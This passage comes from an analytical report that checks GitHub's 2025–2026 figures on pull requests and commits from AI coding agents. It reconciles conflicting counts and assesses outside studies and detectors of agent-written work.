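| May to September 2025 | More than 1 million | Pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent created | One agent, possibly public repositories only | GitHub, 2025 report |
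| September 2025 | About 4 million | Pull requests that AI agents opened | Not stated | The Information, via Quasa and Claw Times |
| March 2026 | More than 17 million | Pull requests that AI agents opened | Not stated | The Information, via Quasa and Claw Times |
| March 2026 | 17% | Share of pull requests that began with an agent's first draft | Detectable agents, very probably in public and private repositories | GitHub's 2026 report, via EconoTimes and Rojas |
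| March 2026 | About 18 million | The number behind the 17% | As above | Inferred from "roughly six times" |
| September 2026 | More than 40%, or 110 million | Pull requests that began with an agent's first draft | As above | GitHub's 2026 report, via EconoTimes and Rojas |

Two figures for March are easy to confuse. The Information counted 17 million pull requests from agents, while GitHub put agents' share of all pull requests at 17%. Both can be right, because GitHub had around 100 million pull requests that month.

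The first row doesn't belong in a series with the others because it counts only pull requests from Copilot's agent. Going from its 1 million to 110 million is a 110-fold rise, or 550-fold if the million is first converted to a monthly average of 200,000, but neither figure measures the growth of agents as a whole. The 4 million for September 2025 is about 20 times Copilot's monthly average. Even if Copilot's million covered only public repositories, and private ones had 81.5% of Copilot's pull requests (their share of all activity in the 2025 report), its total would be only about 1.1 million a month, so most of the 4 million must have come from other agents.

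The two March counts agree much better. GitHub's comes to about 18 million, though "roughly six times" is rounded and would fit anything from 17 to 20 million. The Information's "more than 17 million" is within that range. Outside trackers of coding agents disagree with one another far more widely, so two unrelated counts would be unlikely to match so closely. The Information's number is also too large to cover public repositories alone. Even in October 2026, after half a year of rapid growth, Amplifying's data imply only about 31 million public pull requests a month from people and agents together. Only GitHub can count private pull requests, so The Information's number probably came from GitHub's own data, and GitHub probably used much the same definition in October. In that case, "opened" in Claw Times is loose wording for what GitHub later called a first draft.

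The 4 million figure can't be checked against a second count. It comes from the same source as the 17 million figure and is worded the same way, so it is probably an earlier point in the same series. If so, agent-started pull requests grew about fourfold from September 2025 to March 2026, then about sixfold from March to September 2026.

GitHub's count for March hardly changed between the spring and October. If GitHub got better at detecting agents over the summer, it could have recounted March, because traces such as co-author lines stay in old commits, and the March count should then have risen. Either detection didn't improve much, or GitHub kept its original count for March. If detection did improve and GitHub kept the original count, part of the sixfold rise would come from better detection. The published numbers don't show which of these happened.

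March and September are also different seasons. GitHub recommended in the methodology of its 2025 report comparing a month with the same month a year earlier, because activity varies over the year. The only such comparison for agents is between the third-hand figure of 4 million and the 110 million, a rise of about 27 times. Students returning in September might explain some of the sixfold increase since March, but seasonal changes could not explain all of it.

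### From shares to totals

The coverage of the 2026 report doesn't give the total number of pull requests for either month, so everything in this part is inferred from the published figures. These put September's total below 275 million. Dividing March's roughly 18 million agent-started pull requests by their 17% share gives a total of about 108 million. Subtracting the agent-started pull requests from a month's total gives the number without a detected agent.

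| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-started | About 18 million | 110 million |
| Share of the total | 17% | More than 40% |
| All pull requests opened | About 108 million | Under 275 million |
| Without a detected agent | About 90 million | Under 165 million |

The March column is approximate. If "roughly six times" means 5.5 to 6.5 times, and the 17% is also rounded, the March total could have been anywhere from 97 to 121 million. The September column depends on how far above 40% the share was. At 45%, the total would be 244 million, and 134 million of those would have no detected agent.

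Even so, the number of pull requests without a detected agent almost certainly increased. If it had stayed at 90 million, September's total would have been 200 million and the agents' share 55%, which GitHub would surely have announced as "more than half". If the agents' share was between 40% and 45%, the number of these pull requests grew by roughly 50% to 85% in six months.

Agents' share of pull requests rose from 17% to 40% while GitHub's total grew to about two and a half times its March size. Pull requests from agents and from everyone else both increased. Agents started about 92 million of the additional pull requests, out of at most 167 million, so they account for at least a little over half of the growth. If the total had stayed at March's 108 million, a 40% share would have meant about 43 million from agents and a fall in the rest from 90 million to 65 million. In that case, agents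 would have been taking over work that people used to do.

This is also why the number of agent-started pull requests could rise sixfold while their share rose only from 17% to a bit over 40%. A writer can quote GitHub correctly and make the growth look either dramatic or modest, depending on which figure they choose.

The extra 75 million pull requests without a detected agent may not all be people's own work. That group includes every agent-started pull request that GitHub missed, and it may include Dependabot's updates. If GitHub recognised only 55 of every 100 agent-started pull requests in both March and September, the true numbers would be about 33 million in March and 200 million in September. Subtracting those from the totals leaves about 75 million pull requests in each month, so people's own output would not have grown. Whether people are opening more pull requests therefore depends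 on how many agent-started ones GitHub misses, which nobody outside the company can measure.

### Checking the totals against merged pull requests

EconoTimes reports 1.3 billion merged pull requests for the year to 30 September 2026, an average of 3.5 million a day. A pull request must be opened before it can be merged, so the totals above can't be right if they add up to less than the number merged.

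A rough estimate of the number opened needs a starting point. In GitHub's 2025 report, projects merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month, so suppose that users opened 50 million in September 2025. If the total then grew by a steady percentage each month to 108 million in March, and by a larger steady percentage to 275 million in September, users opened about 1.6 billion pull requests over the year. Projects would have merged about four for every five opened. That is a believable ratio, so the derived totals pass the test. (Whether maintainers accept agents' pull requests as often as other people's is a separate matter.)

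The same method gives a rough figure for the agents' share of the whole year. If their monthly pull requests grew steadily from 4 million to 18 million and then to 110 million, agents started about 420 million over the twelve months, or roughly a quarter of all pull requests opened. The 4 million figure is third-hand, but it hardly affects the estimate, because the first six months contribute only about 60 million of the total. More than a quarter of the 420 million came in September alone. If much of the growth came late in the summer, the agents' share for the year would be lower.

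Monthly merges give a second check. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* describes a technical report in which GitHub said merged pull requests had grown fourfold in a year. The article's other growth figure compares single months, so this one probably does too. If, say, 47 million pull requests were merged in September 2025, nearly 190 million would have been merged in September 2026. Since maintainers merge most pull requests soon after they're opened, the number opened that month can't have been far below 190 million or above the ceiling of 275 million.

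The annual total of merged pull requests rose less, from 518.7 million in the 2025 report to 1.3 billion, which is two and a half times as many. This is consistent with the fourfold rise, because a yearly total combines the busy summer of 2026 with the much quieter autumn before it, while a comparison of two Septembers includes all the growth in between.

The increase of two and a half times is meaningful only if GitHub counted merges the same way in both years. The 2026 totals generally include private repositories, while the 2025 report lists the 518.7 million merges among its figures for public and open source projects. But the 2025 figures can't all be public. GitHub counted 1.12 billion contributions to public projects that year, and its definition of a contribution includes each push and each pull request created. It also reported 986 million pushes. Adding the 518.7 million pull requests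 gives about 1.5 billion, which is more than the public total, so at least one of those two counts must include private repositories.

The yearly totals for merged pull requests are probably among the few figures that readers can safely compare across GitHub's 2025 and 2026 reports, although the dates differ by one month. Rojas gives 402 million as the 2026 report's figure for two years earlier, and the 2025 report gave 402.7 million for the same year. GitHub seems to have carried over its old count unchanged, which it is unlikely to have done if the scope had been different.

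The 2025 report also says that 47.5 million pull requests were created, up from 39.5 million. This would be the ideal baseline for the 275 million, but GitHub didn't state the period it covers. It could be a monthly average for all repositories, which would fit well with 43.2 million merges a month. But it could also be a year's total for public repositories, because if the 986 million pushes were public, fewer than 150 million of the 1.12 billion public contributions are left for pull requests, issues, comments and everything else. The first reading implies twelve times as many pull requests a year as the second, so the figure is too uncertain to use as a baseline.

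### Why the commit counts don't match

Comparing figures from two editions of GitHub's report can be badly misleading, as the commit counts show. The 2025 edition reported 986 million commits for its year. According to Rojas, the 2026 edition reports 34.3 billion, up from 12.9 billion the year before. That is 2.7-fold growth, but comparing the 34.3 billion with the 2025 edition's figure would suggest 35-fold growth.

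GitHub's commit count for roughly the same year has gone from 986 million to 12.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that GitHub recalculated the pushes for 2024 and 2025 using matching definitions and a 12-month window, and it evidently recalculated the commits in a similar way. The coverage doesn't explain which definitions changed, but the 2025 report has enough detail to work out most of the changes.

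The 986 million figure counts pushes, though GitHub called them commits. The same report lists an average of 82.19 million code pushes a month, which adds up to 986 million over twelve months. GitHub's follow-up post, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, repeats the error, with "pushes" in the title and "nearly a billion commits" just below it. The difference matters because the 2026 report has about 1.9 commits for each push.

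Private repositories explain a larger part of the gap. If the 986 million pushes came from public repositories, and public repositories received 18.5% of all contributions, the total for all repositories would be about 5.3 billion pushes. At 1.9 commits per push, that is about 10 billion commits, most of the 12.9 billion. The rest could be automated activity, which GitHub filtered out of its 2025 figures where it could identify it, or there may have been more commits per push in 2025.

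The change of dates matters much less. The year in the 2025 report ran from 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2025, whereas the new one runs from October to September. Moving the earlier year forward by a month replaces September 2024 with September 2025. GitHub had close to 100 million pushes in August 2025 on the old count, and the average for the year before was 65 million a month, so the change might add about 3% to the total, far too little to explain the difference between 986 million and 12.9 billion.

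With the new dates, September 2025 falls between the end of the 2025 report's year and the start of the 2026 report's year. Adding the original totals from the two editions therefore leaves out that month, which is the month of the earliest count of agents' pull requests across the platform.

*Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a GitHub employee, gives a third commit count for 2025, of close to 5 billion. Xu, Zamora and colleagues wrote for the Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries, so they needed a measure that they could assign to countries. They added together the commits that each country's public projects sent and received, and excluded automated activity that they considered unproductive.

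| Count for 2025 | Unit | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 986 million | Pushes, which GitHub also called commits | Probably public repositories, without identifiable bots |
| Close to 5 billion | Commits sent plus commits received | Public projects, without unproductive automated activity |
| 12.9 billion | Commits | Probably public and private repositories |

These numbers may conflict less than they appear to. If most commits in the 5 billion appear once as sent and once as received, there were about 2.5 billion separate public commits. Dividing that by the public share of 18.5% gives 13.5 billion, close to GitHub's restated 12.9 billion. The match could be a coincidence, since it depends on how much double counting there was. Still, it gives some reason to think that the new number is the sound one and that the 986 million was always a count of something narrower.

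The pull request figures seem mostly unaffected by changes in definition between editions. The 17% and the 40% come from the same report, which presumably used one definition for both. A change in definition would affect a share calculated by dividing the 110 million agent-started pull requests by a total from an older edition.

### Kyle Daigle's 275 million commits a week

The restatement also changes the meaning of a much-repeated claim from the spring of 2026. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that there were now 275 million a week. This put GitHub on pace for 14 billion in 2026 if growth stayed linear, which Daigle didn't expect. Claw Times, which quotes the post, calls this a 14-fold increase and attributes it to coding agents. dataqbs (2026), summarising an interview that Daigle gave to Latent Space, has growth of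 1,400%. (Fourteen times as many would be an increase of 1,300%.)

The 1 billion figure is almost certainly the old 986 million, which counted pushes. On the new count, there were 12.9 billion commits in the year to September 2025, or about 247 million a week. If Daigle's 275 million a week is also on the new count, weekly commits were only 11% above that average, and nearly all of the 14-fold increase came from comparing two different measures.

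But the spring 2026 figure of 275 million commits a week, or about 1.2 billion a month, doesn't fit the new commit count either. Tom's Hardware reports that commits grew sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion in September 2026, and EconoTimes says "more than five times", so the count for September 2025 must have been between 1.2 and 1.5 billion. Spring 2026 would then have had no more commits a month than the previous September, although The Information's count of agents' pull requests quadrupled over the same months.

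The year's total makes this even less likely. Suppose GitHub had 1.2 billion commits in every month from October to April. Adding September's 7.38 billion gives less than 16 billion, which leaves 18.5 billion for May through August. Commits would have had to jump to about 4.6 billion a month in May and stay near that level all summer. On 20 August, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported much slower growth.

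Pushes fit the figure of 275 million a week better. The 17.9 billion pushes in the 2026 report average 343 million a week, and a week in the spring, before most of the summer's growth, could well have had 275 million. GitHub had already called pushes commits once. Daigle may have done the same, comparing a newer count of pushes in all repositories with an older count of pushes in public ones. This is a guess, but on every reading that fits the later figures, the two halves of Daigle's comparison used different measures, so the 14-fold increase shouldn't be cited.

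GitHub's 34.3 billion commits also may not be comparable with Daigle's projection of 14 billion, which may have been for pushes. If it was, the comparable number is 17.9 billion, which covers October 2025 to September 2026 instead of the calendar year. Daigle was probably right that growth wouldn't stay linear, though by a smaller margin than the commit totals suggest.

### The rise around June

GitHub says activity picked up around June 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company said this happened as models improved, agent tools and workflows expanded, and more agents ran in the cloud. GitHub didn't name any one of these as the cause.

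Commit counts support the timing. Campbell reported that commits doubled in the four months to August, which is growth of about 19% a month. The traffic caused capacity failures that led to an outage. If monthly commits had grown at a constant rate to 7.38 billion in September, five or six times their level at the start of the year, the year's total would have been about 45 billion, but GitHub reported 34.3 billion. Either commits were lower for most of the year than steady growth would imply and rose steeply towards the end, or GitHub's engineering team, which supplied the September number, counts some commits that the annual report leaves out.

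The timing of the rise is much less certain for pull requests. The coverage gives the agents' share for March and September, and Rojas adds only that it rose in every month measured. It could have jumped in June or climbed evenly. The commit counts can't show which, because many commits never enter a pull request, and new repositories supplied more than half of all commits from June onwards.

The Tom's Hardware headline attributes the whole load to "AI-generated code", including the 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage that GitHub added during the year. Agents are very likely the main reason, but the commit and merge counts cited in the article cover everyone on the platform and don't separate code written by agents from code written by people.

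GitHub's three explanations are also hard to separate. A better model makes it worthwhile to hand over longer tasks, and a cloud agent lets the user start several of them at once and close the laptop. A user with only one of these might not have handed over long tasks or started several at once. Easier detection of cloud agents may also account for part of the rise. Separate monthly shares for cloud and local agents would show which kind grew in June.

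## What independent measurements of agent pull requests find

Nobody outside GitHub can repeat its count, because outsiders see only public repositories and most pull requests are in private ones. Wayne (2026), in *The LLMs yearn for the spines*, used GitHub's search and found about 110 million public pull requests created by people and agents between 1 January and 1 September 2026. GitHub says agents started the same number in September alone, which is a coincidence. If GitHub's total grew at the steady rates used earlier to estimate the whole year, there were nearly 1.2 billion pull requests in those eight months, and only about one in ten was public.

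Outside measurements therefore can't confirm or refute the 40% figure. But they can help determine whether the agents' share really rose or GitHub just got better at detecting their work, and how much of that work GitHub still misses.

### The words in pull request descriptions

Louis Abraham's vocabulary study groups pull requests by the words in their descriptions rather than by agents' traces. Abraham sampled 100 pull requests a day from the start of 2025 and sorted 47,464 of their descriptions into eight groups. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to about 45% in the four weeks to 17 August 2026. The sorting program had no list of suspicious words to search for, according to the project's notes, which Gruber (2026) quotes.

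The method is k-means clustering with KL divergence, according to a summary that hrbrmstr (2026) quoted on Mastodon. In the standard form of this method, the program starts with eight rough groups of descriptions and calculates how often each word occurs in each group. It then compares every description with each group and moves it to the one whose word frequencies fit best. These moves change the frequencies, so the program recalculates them and sorts again until few descriptions change groups.

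KL divergence measures how badly a group's word frequencies fit a description. If a word *w* makes up a share *p(w)* of the description and *q(w)* of the group, the divergence is the sum of *p(w)* × ln(*p(w)*/*q(w)*) over all the words in the description. It is zero if the shares are identical and gets large when words common in the description are rare in the group.

Suppose only the words "fix" and "provenance" count, and a description uses them equally often. In group A, "fix" makes up 90% of the words and "provenance" 10%. In group B, the shares are 60% and 40%. The description's divergence is 0.51 from A and 0.02 from B, so it goes into B.

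The clustering puts every description in one of eight groups, even if it fits none of them well. Abraham chose the number eight, and the 45% would probably have been different with six groups or twelve. One of the other groups consists of French and Spanish descriptions, and others center on subjects such as design, so a group doesn't necessarily correspond to a kind of author. Abraham claims only that one cluster of vocabulary has grown, while Gruber presents the project as showing how repetitive Claude is. Abraham would have needed examples already known to be Claude's to identify its writing.

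Abraham seems to have left out accounts marked as bots, since the summary that hrbrmstr quotes calls the sample "human-attributed". The sample size fits this. Taking 100 descriptions a day for the 594 days from the start of 2025 to 17 August 2026 would have given 59,400. The actual sample is a fifth smaller, which a simple filter for bots and blank descriptions might explain. But the sample can still include pull requests written by agents, because one that Claude Code wrote and submitted through the developer's account counts as "human-attributed", even if it has a public co-author line.

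At an average of about 80 usable descriptions a day, four weeks give about 2,200, with a margin of error of around two percentage points. The rise from 1.0% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

It is also hard to explain by better detection. GitHub's share could have gone up merely because more agents began to sign their work, as Cursor did in early 2026, but the words in a description don't depend on a signature. Wayne found a similar change in one word. By 1 September, more than 17,000 public pull requests from 2026 had "spine" in the title, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025, while the number of public pull requests had risen only about one and a half times. The monthly count of "spine" grew by roughly half each month until April, then doubled in May and again in June, when GitHub says activity picked up. (A new model that happened to like the word could have produced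 the same jump without any more people using agents.)

The vocabulary study is good evidence that AI-assisted writing spread quickly through public pull requests, but it can't show that a machine wrote any particular description. People pick up phrases from the tools and colleagues they work with, and some descriptions were already in the group at the start of 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) dates the earliest Claude Code commits it found to March 2025, so Claude Code probably didn't write those first descriptions.

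A description's group is even weaker evidence of who wrote the code. If a developer fixes something by hand and an agent writes the description, that description may well fall in the growing group, and a developer who writes poor English might ask an agent for a description every time. If an agent drafts the fix for the egg bug and the user writes "eggs round properly now" herself, Abraham's method would put that description in some other group, but it would be wrong to conclude that a person wrote the code.

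### A share of projects

Robbes and colleagues counted projects that had adopted agents. In their sample of 128,018 projects, 12.08% had traces of an agent in their files as of 21 February 2026, and a further 11.51% had traces only in commits. The study's estimate of total adoption is 22.20%, with a high estimate of 28.66%. (The two parts actually add up to 23.59%, slightly more than the main estimate, so the range is the safer thing to cite.)

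A project counts as an adopter if it shows a single trace of agent use, so this share can differ greatly from agents' share of pull requests, and neither can be calculated from the other. In the invented platform with one meal planner and ten established projects, agents started at least one pull request in six of the eleven projects. Adoption there is 55%, while agents start 40% of the pull requests. If the ten established projects had never used an agent, adoption would fall to 9%, but agents would still start 35% of the pull requests, all of them in the meal planner.

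Khosravani and Mockus found 315,426 projects with at least one commit by an AI agent between December 2025 and April 2026. All of these projects had adopted agents by definition, but agents' commits made up only 1.6% of their activity in December and 6.7% in March, not counting ordinary bots.

The adoption figure is also cumulative, because Robbes and colleagues looked at commits back to January 2025. A project that tried an agent once that spring and then gave it up still counts, while GitHub's 40% covers only one month. The 22% to 29% of projects in February therefore shouldn't be read as roughly agreeing with GitHub's 17% of pull requests in March.

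The sample also leaves out most of GitHub. Only 130,621 projects qualified. Each needed at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and a commit in the previous three months, and it couldn't be a fork. The researchers drew up the list on 29 August 2025, so it excludes repositories created since then, where agents seem to be most active.

Within those limits, the study shows that by early 2026 agents had spread well beyond throwaway projects, and that larger and more mature projects had adopted them at similar rates to smaller ones. Nearly half of the adopters that Robbes and colleagues found had no agent configuration file. If new repositories are similar, then when GitHub compares repositories with and without such a file, the group without one contains many projects that use agents.

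### Shares of pull requests in chosen projects

Three other measurements do give a share of pull requests. AI World's series covers critical open-source repositories selected by the Open Source Security Foundation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers about a thousand repositories with at least five pull requests in the quarter, and counts those with traceable AI use. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents had supported 18,375 of 114,134 merged pull requests (16%) in Java projects.

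| Source | Repositories | Period | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI World | 1 million critical ones | October 2025 | 2% |
| AI World | 1 million critical ones | May 2026 | 10% |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | 1,009 | January to March 2026 | 10.3% |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | 1,152 | April to June 2026 | 16.8% |
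| *Testing with Coding Agents* | Java projects with agent activity | Two-fifths from the study's last two months | 16% of merged |
| GitHub's 2026 report | Very probably public and private | March 2026 | 17% |
| GitHub's 2026 report | Very probably public and private | September 2026 | More than 40% |

All the independently measured shares are below GitHub's September figure, but none of them covers September, and the two with more than one date were still rising steeply at their last measurement. In the thousand repositories, the share rose by almost two-thirds from one quarter to the next. AI World reports that the number of agent pull requests in critical projects grew sixfold between September 2025 and March 2026. Third-hand counts for the whole platform grew about fourfold over the same months, so agent pull requests seem to have grown at least as fast in critical projects as elsewhere,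 though from a very low base.

The March comparison is more useful. GitHub reported 17% for that month, while the share in the thousand repositories averaged 10.3% from January through March. Since the share was rising, it was probably somewhat above 10.3% in March alone. The remaining gap is no larger than one would expect between established projects and a platform with many new ones, so it gives no reason to think that GitHub's March figure was badly wrong.

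The 10.3% and 16.8% are weighted by contributors, so a repository with many core developers counts for more than one with few. Counting every pull request equally, as GitHub does, gives 17.2% for the second quarter. The weighting makes little difference in this sample, unlike on the platform with the meal planner, where most of the agents' work came from one project.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also measures the size of pull requests. From April to June, the 16.8% of submitted pull requests with traceable AI use contained 22.5% of the submitted lines of code. If that were true across GitHub, agents' share of the lines in pull requests would be higher than their share of pull requests. But the data comes from a thousand established repositories, so it is weak evidence about GitHub as a whole in September.

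In AI World's series, human-authored pull requests in the critical repositories rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, while agents' share also rose. GitHub's totals implied the same pattern across the platform, with more pull requests from both agents and everyone else. AI World then reports that human-authored work declined for two months after March. It notes that agents would overtake people within a year at this pace, but calls that projection seemingly unrealistic. Two months of decline are weak evidence of a trend, especially as AI World sees a dip every April.

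The Java study is the least suitable for checking the 40% figure. It includes only merged pull requests, and its repositories were chosen because agents were active in them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also samples only repositories that already have agent-authored pull requests. It gives each repository equal weight when averaging the agents' share, so a project with three pull requests counts as much as one with three thousand. The paper warns against reading its figures as a description of GitHub as a whole.

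### Counting agents' pull requests directly

AIDev, which Li and colleagues released in 2025, is the best-known public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives its full size as 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories. The data run from December 2024 to 30 July 2025, and the May 2026 update changed only the metadata. A paper from late 2026 that uses AIDev may therefore describe agents as they were more than a year earlier.

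A partial successor, *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), uses an expanded AIDev table, downloaded in August 2026, with 71,677 pull requests from six agents in 6,673 repositories. The data run to October 2025, which doesn't quite match the July cut-off, so the curated table and the full collection may have different end dates. Neither covers March or September 2026.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests by searching GH Archive, a public record of events on GitHub, for agents' signatures. The paper treats its counts as lower bounds, and its data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete.

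These numbers are far smaller than 110 million in a month, but they are older and cover only public repositories. Agents reportedly opened about 4 million pull requests in September 2025. If 18.5% of those were public, the same share as for activity in general that year, that makes about 740,000. A total of 2.8 million is the right order of magnitude for a period in which agent use grew from almost nothing, so the outside counts and GitHub's later figure can both be roughly correct.

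AIDev is a much less reliable guide to which agents people use. The table compares AIDev's counts with the commits that Khosravani and Mockus found for the same agents in data up to late 2025. The last column comes from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Share of AIDev | Commits found | Account that opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
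| Codex | 814,522 | 87.3% | 843 | The developer's |
| Copilot cloud agent | 50,447 | 5.4% | 1,127,201 | Its own |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 3.5% | 0 | The developer's |
| Devin | 29,744 | 3.2% | 215,998 | Its own |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 0.6% | 850,157 | The developer's |

Codex dominates one column and is almost absent from the next, while the reverse is true of Claude Code. The census of 180 million repositories takes its pull request counts for these two agents from AIDev, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Khosravani and Mockus checked whether a difference in dates alone explained the reversal. For the months that AIDev covers, they found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev has Claude Code pull requests in 1,915. They calculate that a census of pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where commits reveal Claude Code. Searching commits works even less well for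 Codex, finding it in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev has Codex pull requests.

In some of the missing repositories, developers may have pushed Claude Code's commits directly, without opening pull requests, and GitHub's 40% figure also excludes such commits. Even so, to approximate GitHub's count, an outsider has to search both the pull requests and the commits in them and remove the duplicates.

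The search terms also go out of date. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists traces for many agents with the number of matches on GitHub on 20 October 2025, and warns that the list won't last. Even on that day, a search for branches starting with Devin's name gave about 49,800 matches, while a search for its author name gave about 14,800. A researcher who reused either search a year later and found fewer matches couldn't easily tell whether people were using Devin less or the format of its traces had changed.

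### How accurate the detectors are

Researchers have measured fairly well how often detectors mistake human work for an agent's. Robbes and colleagues checked 398 flagged pull requests by hand and found one false match. Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 items by hand. Every match on an agent's own account was correct. Matches on an author's name, which is how detectors find Aider, were correct 86.8% of the time in the later of their two datasets.

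Measuring how much agent work the detectors miss is much harder, because it requires a list of all agent work, including work that left no trace. Khosravani and Mockus say they don't know what share of it they found. They can show only that one method finds far less than several methods combined. Unless GitHub has records that show what share it detects, it doesn't know either, and nobody can correct the 40% by dividing it by a known detection rate.

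A style-based detector could in principle fill the gap. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports the F1 score of 97.2% mentioned earlier, but only for telling five agents apart when an agent is known to be the author. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tested the harder problem of telling agents from people, using 33,580 agent pull requests from AIDev and 6,618 that AIDev labels as human. Ghaleb removed co-author lines, links, standard text and the agents' names before training so that the detector could not rely on them.

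On equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, the detector reached an F1 of 0.89. With only the title and description, it reached 0.85, and 0.81 on repositories outside its training data. These scores are much higher than the roughly 60% accuracy that *Agentic Very Much* gives for detection without co-author lines. The code alone gave an F1 of only 0.65, so the detector identified agents mostly by how they describe a change.

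This partly supports Abraham's approach, since descriptions evidently carry a lot of information about who wrote them. But it also confirms the weakness, because if nearly all the signal is in the text, a detector can't easily distinguish an agent that wrote the code from one that only wrote the description.

A detector with an F1 of 0.89 can also overstate the agents' share when agents are rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 89% of agents' pull requests and 89% of people's, and that agents drafted 10 of 100 pull requests with no visible trace. It would flag about 9 of those 10, but also about 10 of the 90 that people wrote. It would put the agents' share at 19%, nearly twice the true figure, and more than half of the pull requests it flagged would be people's work.

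Ghaleb also looked for agents among the pull requests that AIDev labels as human, and found that 334 of the 6,618, or 5.0%, disclosed AI help in their text. Identifying agents by account name would have missed all of them. The detector, which had no access to those disclosures, rated 10.5% of the "human" pull requests as more likely than not to be an agent's. Ghaleb treats this as an upper bound because the detector was trained on the same doubtful labels. Disclosures were nearly eight times as common among the pull requests it rated most likely to be an agent's as in the whole set, so its ratings clearly reflected some real AI use.

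All of this data comes from 2025, and most of it is from Codex. Claude Code, which now leads Amplifying's public count by a wide margin, was the hardest of the five agents to identify without its markers, with an F1 of 0.45. But that score is based on only 458 examples, and newer versions may write quite differently. Nobody seems to have tested a detector on pull requests from September 2026.

### An illustration: how 40% could become 67%

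The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. If GitHub detected an agent in 40 of every 100 pull requests, and agents also drafted 45% of the other 60, that would add 27, for a total of 67. If September had 275 million pull requests, the largest possible total, agents would have started about 184 million of them instead of 110 million.

The 45% comes from the vocabulary study, and using it this way requires several assumptions:

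- Private repositories, which supply most of GitHub's count, have the same share of these descriptions as public ones.
- The share was the same in September as in the four weeks to 17 August.
- An agent drafted the code in every pull request whose description is in Abraham's group, and in none of the others.
- The 60% that GitHub didn't classify as agent-started resembles Abraham's sample, which apparently left out bots. If the 60% includes Dependabot, for instance, the 45% shouldn't apply to all of it.
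- The wording is just as common among pull requests without a detected agent as among those with one.

If the third assumption is wrong, the true share could be below 67% because some people use an agent only to write the description, or above it because some agents' descriptions don't fit the group. Codex is probably one of those agents, since Ghaleb found its text much shorter than that of the other agents.

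The last assumption is the hardest to believe. If the wording comes from agents, it should be much more common in pull requests where GitHub has detected an agent. Abraham's sample must contain many of those, because most agents submit their work through people's accounts. In AIDev, the three agents that do so supplied 91% of the pull requests. The thousand repositories from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* show signs of the same thing. If the 17.2% applies to all 285,088 of their pull requests from April to June, about 49,000 had traceable AI use. Only about 29,500 came from accounts that the study doesn't count as human, so at least 19,500 of those with traceable AI use must have come from people's accounts.

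The total depends heavily on how much the detected pull requests overlap with Abraham's group. Suppose 40 of 100 pull requests are detected and 45 of the 100 have descriptions in that group. If the wording is equally common among detected and undetected pull requests, 18 of the 45 are detected and 27 are not. Adding those 27 to the 40 detected gives a total of 67%. If 32 of the 40 detected pull requests have the wording, only 13 others do, and the total is 53%. If all 40 have it, only 5 others do, and the total is 45%.

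## Whether agent-started pull requests become accepted changes

In September 2026, 90% of pull requests involving agents were merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests, according to NEWSru.co.il's account of GitHub's report. In February, the rate for pull requests involving agents was 83%, lower than the rate for the others.

The gap in agents' favor could come from several things unrelated to the code, so it doesn't establish that agents now write better code than people. Where researchers have compared agents and people within the same projects, agents have mostly done worse.

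### The groups and the time windows

GitHub's comparisons don't all use the same groups or the same months.

| Measure | Period | With an agent | Without | How the coverage describes the agents' group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged within two weeks | February 2026 | 83% | Above 83% | With agents' participation |
| Merged within two weeks | September 2026 | 90% | About 86% | With agents' participation |
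| Changed more than one file | Not stated | About 87% | 79% | Agent-started |

"Participation" may also cover pull requests that a person drafted and an agent only added to, such as the one where Copilot wrote the five-egg test. These could raise the agents' acceptance rate, because a maintainer who asks for one more test usually means to accept the rest.

The coverage does not include the February merge rate for pull requests without agents. It must have been above 83%, since pull requests with agents were merged less often, but the size of the gap is unknown. The 17% share is from March, and there is no merge rate for that month.

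The two-week limit also means that slow reviews lower the rate, because a pull request merged on day 15 counts the same as a rejected one.

If agents started 40% to 45% of pull requests in September, the two rates imply 214 to 241 million merges that month, but the growth in merges suggested only about 190 million. The lower estimate was rough, which may explain the difference. GitHub may also have excluded some pull requests, such as those that their authors withdrew, when it calculated the rates.

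Rojas points out that a change to several files can mean more for a reviewer to check. A multi-file change can also add very little. The egg fix changes one line in one file and counts as a multi-file change only because it adds a test in another. Some files, such as the automatically generated list of a program's dependencies, change in nearly every pull request.

Older data seem to show the opposite. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones, all from the AIDev dataset, which ends in mid-2025. According to a later paper's summary, the agents' changes were smaller and touched fewer places. The difference may be because people have given agents bigger jobs since then, or because the private repositories in GitHub's count differ from the public ones in AIDev. Neither source gives a typical number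 of lines for September 2026.

### Why a higher merge rate doesn't show better code

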